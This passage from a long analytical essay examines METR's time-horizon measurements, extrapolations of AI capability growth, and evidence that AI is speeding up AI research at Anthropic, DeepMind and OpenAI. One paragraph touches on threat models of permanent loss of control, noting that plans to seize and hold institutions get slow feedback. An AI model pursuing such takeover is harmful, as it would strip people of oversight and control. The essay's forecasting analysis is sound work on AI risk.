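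An AI with a 16-hour horizon might not be able to replace two days of an employee's work. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people timed on them started without prior context. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

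These limits matter less for hacking, where test results carry over to real use fairly well. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and a hacker breaking into an unfamiliar network is also an outsider.

A task's length must also come from its difficulty. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task for METR is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

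### The results up to May 2026

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), tested 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. It found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months, or grown roughly 3.3-fold a year.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of its results, followed by a later estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

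| AI system | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

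METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The estimate here is 55% higher because METR changed the tasks. The same change lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

The new task suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one. METR thinks the new suite is better overall, though its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Still, the doubling time shifted by about a month mostly because the tasks changed, so the figure is only approximate.

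The choice of starting date matters even more. On the January 2026 figures, the doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Progress seems to have sped up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) had already estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024, compared with 210 historically. But shorter periods include fewer models, so a couple of unusually good releases can change the estimate more.

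Nguyen and Fithian found another reason for caution about the early part of the curve. They used a more flexible statistical model to estimate how hard each task is for AI. In their estimates, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, and difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. An AI could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with fairly little improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, took far more. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of that range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it, so part of the rapid growth between them required little improvement. This cannot explain the rapid growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

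By early 2026 the best models failed few of the tasks used to test them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that went wrong within weeks. In January, Ajeya Cotra had guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

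Cotra doesn't take that number literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end is almost exactly METR's estimate for Opus 4.5. The interval alone would allow for no improvement between the two models, but that is too pessimistic because both were tested on largely the same tasks, and tasks that inflate one model's score will probably inflate the other's. The evidence that Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 is much stronger than the evidence that it was 2.3 times better.

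METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart on 8 May 2026. The same day it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human timings for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' work and easily cost over a million dollars. For tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours), the same number of timings would take 200,000 hours, cost more than $60 million at the same rate, and need at least a year to complete. If horizons are growing tenfold a year, AI could go from being far from able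 to do the new tasks to handling much longer ones while people were still being timed. Past a certain task length, then, METR will have to rely on estimated times or another kind of test.

### The update of November 2026

In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on skills that could help speed up AI research. They added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended.

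On tasks that a program can check, they found that AI is still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. (It describes the original chart as showing a doubling every four months. That is close to the January 2026 figure for models since 2023. The headline finding of March 2025 was seven months.)

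Models did worse where the work called for judgement. In one test, they designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Models had improved at designing evaluations, though. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could narrowly pass METR's bar and still not be worth using. Either way, ratings on a rough scale at two points in time are not enough to estimate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

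The difference between the two kinds of task probably comes from how AI systems are trained. Much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. This method works well when a computer can easily score thousands of attempts. It is much harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as when a scientist picks a research direction and finds out two years later whether it was any good.

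The arrival premise may therefore hold sooner for some dangers than for others. Breaking into a computer gives quick and fairly clear feedback, so models should get better at hacking as they get better at coding. A plan to take and keep control of important institutions gives slow feedback and few chances to practise. If models keep lagging at such work, the trend in software tasks will make permanent loss of control look closer than it is. However, long software tasks already require some good judgement, and if that carries over, the lag could be short.

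### Extending the line

If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, the time it takes to grow from a starting length $h$ to a target length $H$ is

$$\text{months} = d \times \log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

A sensible starting point is 16 hours, the longest time horizon that METR considered reliable in May 2026. METR's notice suggests that the best model had reached about that level. From there, a working month of about 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings away.

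The long-run doubling time is seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates faster growth from the January 2026 results, at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. That falls between METR's figures for models since 2023 (4.3 months) and since 2024 (2.9 months).

GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, a gap of 2.5 doublings. METR reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends, so the table uses a constant gap. Under this assumption, an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours.

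| Target | Doublings from May 2026 | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | 3.4 | 12 months (May 2027) | 24 months (May 2028) |
| Year-long tasks, 50% success | 7.0 | 25 months (June 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | 5.8 | 21 months (February 2028) | 41 months (October 2029) |
| Year-long tasks, 80% success | 9.4 | 34 months (March 2029) | 66 months (November 2031) |

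Requiring 80% success delays each target by about nine months at the faster rate and seventeen months at the slower. These delays are modest despite the large difference in reliability because exponential growth closes even big gaps fairly quickly.

The same feature makes the dates fairly insensitive to the starting point. Starting from the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 gives month-long tasks in about April 2027 or April 2028, almost the same as before. But the confidence interval for that model is wide. If its true horizon was 5.3 hours, month-long tasks were 18 months away at the faster rate and 35 at the slower. If it was 66 hours, they were 5 or 9 months away.

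*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) helps to separate the two kinds of error. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the dates above by four months at the faster rate or eight at the slower. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might make the doubling time itself wrong.

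An indirect estimate gives a more recent starting point at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a reconstruction that derives METR-style horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for general ability. The reconstruction puts the leading 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. From there, month-long tasks at 80% success would arrive in mid-2027 or early 2028, earlier than in the table. Naam disputes the 26.7-hour figure because it is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real work inside the company.

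Extrapolations like these have already had a short test. In a comment on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's post about the 2025 paper, a co-author wrote that continuing the trend gave AI with a one-month horizon in 2027 or in 2029–2030, and that these dates roughly bracketed the team's uncertainty. The horizon has since grown faster than the slower projection assumed. The 2027 date is still plausible, and even doubling every seven months would now produce a one-month horizon in 2028, because the current horizon is longer than that projection expected.

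The same author explained why the paper left out a still faster possibility, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. An AI that could do anything a person can would have no finite horizon at all, since no task would be too long for it, and a steady exponential never gets there. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the times add up to

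$$7 + 7(0.9) + 7(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{7}{1-0.9} = 70 \text{ months}$$

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 70 months, or after 35 months if each takes 20% less. The author thought that choosing between 10% and 20% would be too speculative for an academic paper, because the data hardly constrain the choice. METR found that a plain exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time.

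METR also considered a curve that levels off, but rejected it because the data showed no sign of growth slowing. That choice is reasonable, but the lack of a slowdown so far is little evidence that growth won't slow later, because the early part of a levelling-off curve looks just like an exponential. Small changes in the data can also put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

The trend could slow considerably and still support the arrival premise. Year-long tasks at 80% success are 9.4 doublings of the horizon away. Reaching them would take more than twenty years only if each doubling took more than 25 months, which is more than three times the average since 2019 and about seven times the recent doubling time. It would take more than ten years only if each doubling took more than 13 months.

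Those thresholds are for software. In a follow-up study, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in a field is a hundred times shorter than in software, that field is 6.6 doublings behind. If it improves at the same rate as software, it will reach each target about two years later at the faster rate and nearly four years later at the slower one. In both cases it would still reach the targets well within twenty years. The extrapolation is much less informative about biological weapons, where most of the remaining obstacles are physical.

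### What drives the trend, and what could run short

A trend can continue only as long as its causes do. AI has improved mainly because companies have used more computing power, or compute, to train it, and because researchers have found better algorithms, which get more ability out of each unit of compute. Growth in compute in turn comes from higher spending and from chips that do more calculations per dollar. These multiply together. If $S$ is spending, $c$ the compute that a dollar buys and $a$ the efficiency of the algorithms, then

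$$\text{effective compute} = S \times c \times a$$

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of what happens when one of these stalls. Suppose that each year spending doubles, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, with compute and algorithms each contributing a factor of three. If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving, effective compute would grow threefold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If the time horizon follows effective compute, its doubling time would rise from seven months to fourteen. Year-long tasks at 80% success would then be about eleven years away, instead of the five and a half in the table.

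That would be a serious slowdown, but more dangerous systems could still arrive within a decade or two. The slowdown could be worse, however, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. If compute stopped growing, their work would probably slow down too.

Spending looks like the first of these to run short. A sum that doubles every year is 16 times larger after four years, so a company that spent $5 billion on training in 2026 would need $80 billion in 2030. Few companies could keep that up without revenue to match, and none could do it indefinitely, since the economy grows far more slowly. Even with enough money, chip factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build, so a developer that wants them in 2030 has to order them well before then. Algorithmic progress has no such obvious limit, but it depends on discoveries that can't be scheduled.

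Growth could also slow because of how companies divide their training compute. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning is that a company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can raise that share to 10%, and then to 50%, so for a while reinforcement learning compute grows far faster than the total. Once it makes up a large share of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total does.

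The evidence for this is mixed. Greenblatt noted in 2025 that developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning without any very large jump in ability. He had thought an eight-hour horizon was realistically possible by that August, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. That suggests reinforcement learning was less powerful than some people expected, so there would also be less of a boost to lose. The November 2026 update found continued exponential growth on tasks that a program can check, when by this account the slowdown could already have begun. But a mild slowdown would be hard to see at the top of METR's range, where the uncertainty about a single model can span several doublings.

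AI could have the opposite effect by helping researchers improve algorithms faster than people could alone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

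## Is AI speeding up the research that produces it?

The dates that METR's trend implies all assume that researchers go on improving AI at a steady rate. If AI systems now do part of the research, and each new system does more of it than the last, the rate will rise and powerful AI will come sooner than a steady trend suggests. Year-long software tasks at 80% success, for instance, are about five and a half years from May 2026 if the horizon doubles every seven months. Research at twice that pace would get there in under three years, and research that kept getting faster would need less. (The estimate that uses the more recent doubling time can't be halved in the same way, because AI was probably already helping to build the newer models.)

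When AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more, the feedback is usually called *recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term more narrowly, only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and the company adds that "we are not there yet" and may never be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the loosest definitions fit almost any technology, since people have always used tools to make better tools. It therefore focuses on *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if nobody adds more human researchers or computing power. Nearly all the evidence from 2026 is about AI helping human researchers, and whether the acceleration could sustain itself is mostly a theoretical question.

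### A score that outlasts its tests

To see whether progress has sped up, researchers need a measure of ability that works for several years, and single benchmarks rarely do. Early models score close to zero on a hard test and later ones close to 100%, after which the test can't tell good models apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks through item response theory, as the reference page *Epoch AI* explains. Examiners use the same method to compare students who sat different papers. In a common version of the method,

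$$\text{expected score of model } m \text{ on test } b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ the test's difficulty and $a_b$ how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A computer picks the values that best match all the known results at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models link the tests together.

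The score's units are arbitrary, so a claim that progress has doubled means that the score now rises by twice as many points a year, not that the models are twice as useful.

Anthropic uses its own version, which METR calls AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, and outsiders can't recompute them.

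### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside study so far of how AI is speeding up its own development. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

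METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. When METR changed how it analysed the data, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

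The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make their scores a poor basis for judging Anthropic's.

Much also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that released models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

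The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. The main estimate is that each year Anthropic makes an extra 0.9 years of progress, measured at its earlier pace. If the 80% guess is right, AI would account for about 0.7 of those extra years and other causes for about 0.2. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

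One rival explanation is that Anthropic trained bigger models. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, suggested that the model belonged to a new and larger tier, so the jump might be temporary. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This makes a purely compute-based explanation much less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a company can put an unusual share of its compute into one model.

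METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could list what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic offered one METR team member a job during the talks. The member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

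So readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. One reason to give it some weight is that the result went against expectations. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The finding bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. The main estimate of 1.9 is just below that doubling, while the estimate of 1.4 is some way below it. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July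 models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

### From double the progress to ten times the labour

Doubling overall progress would take far more than double the research work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates that it would take about ten times as much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The estimate has three steps, each with assumptions that one can question.

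Cotra starts from the idea that a model's ability depends on effective compute. Because training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply together, their growth rates add. Let $g_T$ be the growth rate of training compute and $g_A$ the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, both on a logarithmic scale. If total growth doubles while compute grows no faster than before, the new rate for algorithms has to be

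$$g_A' = 2(g_A+g_T)-g_T = 2g_A+g_T$$

In the earlier example of ninefold growth a year, compute and algorithms each contributed a factor of three. Twice that pace is a factor of $9^2 = 81$ a year. Compute still supplies only three, so algorithms have to supply 27, and since $27 = 3^3$, they must improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms had already been contributing twice as much as compute, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. This step assumes that ability tracks effective compute and that training compute did not grow faster. METR supports the second assumption.

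Finding better algorithms takes labour, meaning people or AI systems doing the thinking and coding, and it also takes compute to run experiments. Cotra combines them with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics. If $L$ is research labour and $K$ is compute for experiments, the rate of discovery is

$$R = L^{1/2}K^{1/2}$$

With $K$ fixed, discoveries grow as the square root of labour, so an algorithmic speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

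Setting both exponents to one half assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. Tripling the rate of discovery would take about 5 times the labour if labour's exponent were two thirds, and 27 times if it were one third. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute, though less and less efficiently. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) makes the same assumption for scientists and compute, and tests whether its results hold under a stricter one.

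Cotra's last step, which relies more on judgement than the other two, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute was enough to offset this and keep progress steady. When the pace of progress doubles, researchers use up the easy ideas faster, so they need more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the labour needed is "maybe" ten times what people alone would supply, but calls the number very uncertain.

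Cotra compares a tenfold uplift of this kind to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and thinking, typing and holding meetings ten times as fast. Giving every researcher nine assistants would usually help less, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done.

The answer depends heavily on which of METR's estimates we start from. The table repeats the calculation for four of them, assuming that algorithms and compute contributed equally in the past and that labour and experiments matter equally. It leaves out the last step, about ideas getting harder to find.

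| Overall progress compared with before | Algorithmic progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

All the values in the left-hand column come from METR's own analyses, so a reader who trusts the method but not the choice of data could conclude that AI's effect on AI research is anything from modest help to drastic change.

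Cotra points out that ten is close to the uplift of about twelve that Anthropic's staff informally say they get from internal models. That is weaker support than it looks, because people probably find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI. When the company reported an uplift of four in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a fourfold speed-up in everything the staff did was very unlikely. Output counts don't settle the matter either, because writing code is only part of the job. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but Thomas Kwa, in one of METR's *Notes*, inferred from this only that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

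Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing better AI that speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside forecasters have projected. That forecast assumes the rate will keep rising, but METR's headline figure only compares the rate before October 2025 with the rate after. A single increase could produce the same figure as the start of a continuing acceleration.

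### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI report

Google DeepMind gave a very different account in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

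The head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He did not claim that the process runs on its own, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

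These statements may not conflict. Faisal counts four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, each with a different trade-off between speed and depth. A company can release versions of a model more often without its best model improving any faster. AI could also be a major factor in steady progress, because if ideas are getting harder to find, DeepMind may need AI's help just to stay on its old trend. The October account is better evidence of DeepMind's pace because it came with a measured trend, whereas the reports of the interview give no figure for any speed-up.

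It is less clear how to reconcile DeepMind's steady trend with Anthropic's steeper one. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in its research. The two indexes may also measure different things, and outsiders cannot compare them because both companies build them partly from private data.

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on its own research in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

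By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The ratio had only just passed one in June. OpenAI counted every eight hours of running time as an agent-workday, so one agent running around the clock counts as three workdays a day, whether or not it finds anything useful. Fortune's article *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) therefore overstates what the figure shows by summarising it as agents doing three days' work for every one that researchers do.

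Other figures from OpenAI measure research more directly. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company notes that its compute had also grown a lot. Agents became good enough at fixing problems with research infrastructure that one team stopped holding its advice sessions. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

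OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than these measures, and did not estimate by how much, but it judged that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's November follow-up, looks at where the agents' performance is still uneven. Companies have commercial reasons to claim success at this, but OpenAI's account also helps people who want a slowdown, and Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped for one.

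### Could the feedback run out?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the most ambitious version of the idea, the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argues that this would take very fast growth, sustained for a long time, and that the hypothesis's best-known philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, have not given enough evidence to expect it. He doubts such growth partly because good ideas get harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, and physical resources are limited.

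Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that continuing to double chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. The doublings continued because the industry kept adding researchers. AI labour can grow much faster than any industry can hire, but it will speed up progress only if it grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty.

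Whether AI research speeds itself up depends partly on how much it needs experiments as well as labour. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the AI labour those chips supply but takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before. If only labour matters, each doubling takes $1.5/2 = 0.75$ times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If experiments matter as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, then with compute fixed, doubling the labour multiplies research output by only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Each doubling then takes about $1.5/1.41 = 1.06$ times as long as the last, so progress gradually slows.

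AI did all the research in both of those cases, and only the importance of experiments differed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore treats full automation and self-sustaining acceleration as different things, and criticises writers who assume that one guarantees the other. In practice, companies are still buying more chips, so progress could speed up for years without being self-sustaining.

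Scarce compute could limit AI research much more than Cotra's formula allows. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure how well research labour can replace compute, known as the *elasticity of substitution* between them. The elasticity is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function. Well above 1, extra labour can largely make up for missing compute. Near 0, more of one is no use without more of the other, as with drivers and lorries. In the paper's baseline model, labour and compute are substitutable. An alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, gives an elasticity of about 0. The data were limited and two reasonable models gave opposite answers, so the question was far from settled in 2025.

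METR's assessment is some evidence against the answer near 0. If labour were nearly useless without more compute, AI labour could hardly have caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's progress. But METR did not verify how Anthropic allocates its compute, so the company may have given more of it to experiments at the same time. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding covers only a short period, and Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. OpenAI expects that compute may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

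The work that still requires people could limit how much AI speeds up research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that all contribute to the result and can't easily substitute for one another. Better AI can do its own tasks more efficiently and take over tasks that only people could do before. Efficiency alone can speed up research only so much. If a project needs ten hours of work and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the project still takes an hour, so it can't go more than ten times as fast.

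This gives a rough check on the tenfold uplift. If every task is indispensable, Anthropic's researchers could have reached it only if the work still done at human speed had previously taken up at most a tenth of their time. That seems hard to achieve with systems that need a person's help with most half-day tasks, as OpenAI's did. But it is possible, because correcting a system's work can take two minutes when the task would have taken six hours. Researchers can also drop slow steps, or replace one careful experiment with fifty hasty ones.

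Thorstad's remaining objections are harder to apply to the next few years. Physical limits on energy and chips mean that growth must stop eventually, but it could still continue until AI becomes dangerous. He also argues that performance tends to rise far more slowly than the resources behind it, citing examples such as chess ratings, which rose only steadily as computing power grew exponentially. The same is roughly true of AI's scores on the ECI. But METR's time horizon grew exponentially over the same period, so how fast "intelligence" has grown depends a good deal on what one measures.

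Thorstad's case is strong against anyone who is confident that superintelligence will arrive within a year. It does much less to weaken the arrival premise, which doesn't require a singularity and would hold even if AI research slowed to its long-run pace.

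## Are these trends a sound guide to real-world ability?

Even estimates of the long-run pace of progress come from tests, mostly of software work. A forecast that extends this pace could fail if growth soon levels off, if the measurements are too rough, or if AI does much better on tests than at work. Results so far are evidence against an early levelling-off, and rough measurements mostly shift the forecast dates by months. The gap between tests and work is more serious. In late 2026, OpenAI and Google published internal figures that put AI's horizon on real tasks far below what METR's trend implies.

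### An exponential, or the start of an S-curve?

Many technologies improve along an S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve. Growth is exponential at first, then slows, and finally levels off at a ceiling. Let $E$ be the horizon that AI would reach if it went on doubling at regular intervals, and $K$ the ceiling. The S-curve is then

$$h = \frac{E}{1+E/K}$$

While $E$ is far below $K$, the denominator is close to 1 and the two curves almost coincide. The table uses an invented ceiling of 100 hours.

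| Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.99 hours |
| 4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 16 hours | 13.8 hours |
| 64 hours | 39 hours |
| 256 hours | 72 hours |

METR's confidence interval for a single model often runs from half the estimate to double it, which is too wide to distinguish 13.8 hours from 16. The curves separate clearly only around the S-curve's inflection point, at half its ceiling, where it stops getting steeper and begins to flatten.

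METR's original paper fitted a sigmoid and placed its inflection point far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's figures for 15 leading models and placed the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

Their result depends heavily on how they measured the fit. METR works with the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. On their measure, missing a three-hour horizon by 30 minutes counts 36 times as much as missing GPT-4's by 5 minutes, although 5 minutes was nearly the whole of GPT-4's horizon. The shape of the curve therefore depends almost entirely on the most recent models. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential,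 but METR did not fit its curve to minimise that error, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

Later results are a better test. A simple sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which Ge and colleagues place in mid-2025. The leading models of that time had horizons of between one and a half and two hours in their data, so the curve should level off at roughly three to four hours. On the same set of tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the newest model in that data, at 4.8 hours, though with an interval wide enough to include the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5.3, and by May the best model had apparently reached 16. METR's change of tasks explains little of this increase, since it raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by only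 11%. The simple sigmoid has failed as a forecast, although Ge and colleagues had said that they weren't offering a rigorous one.

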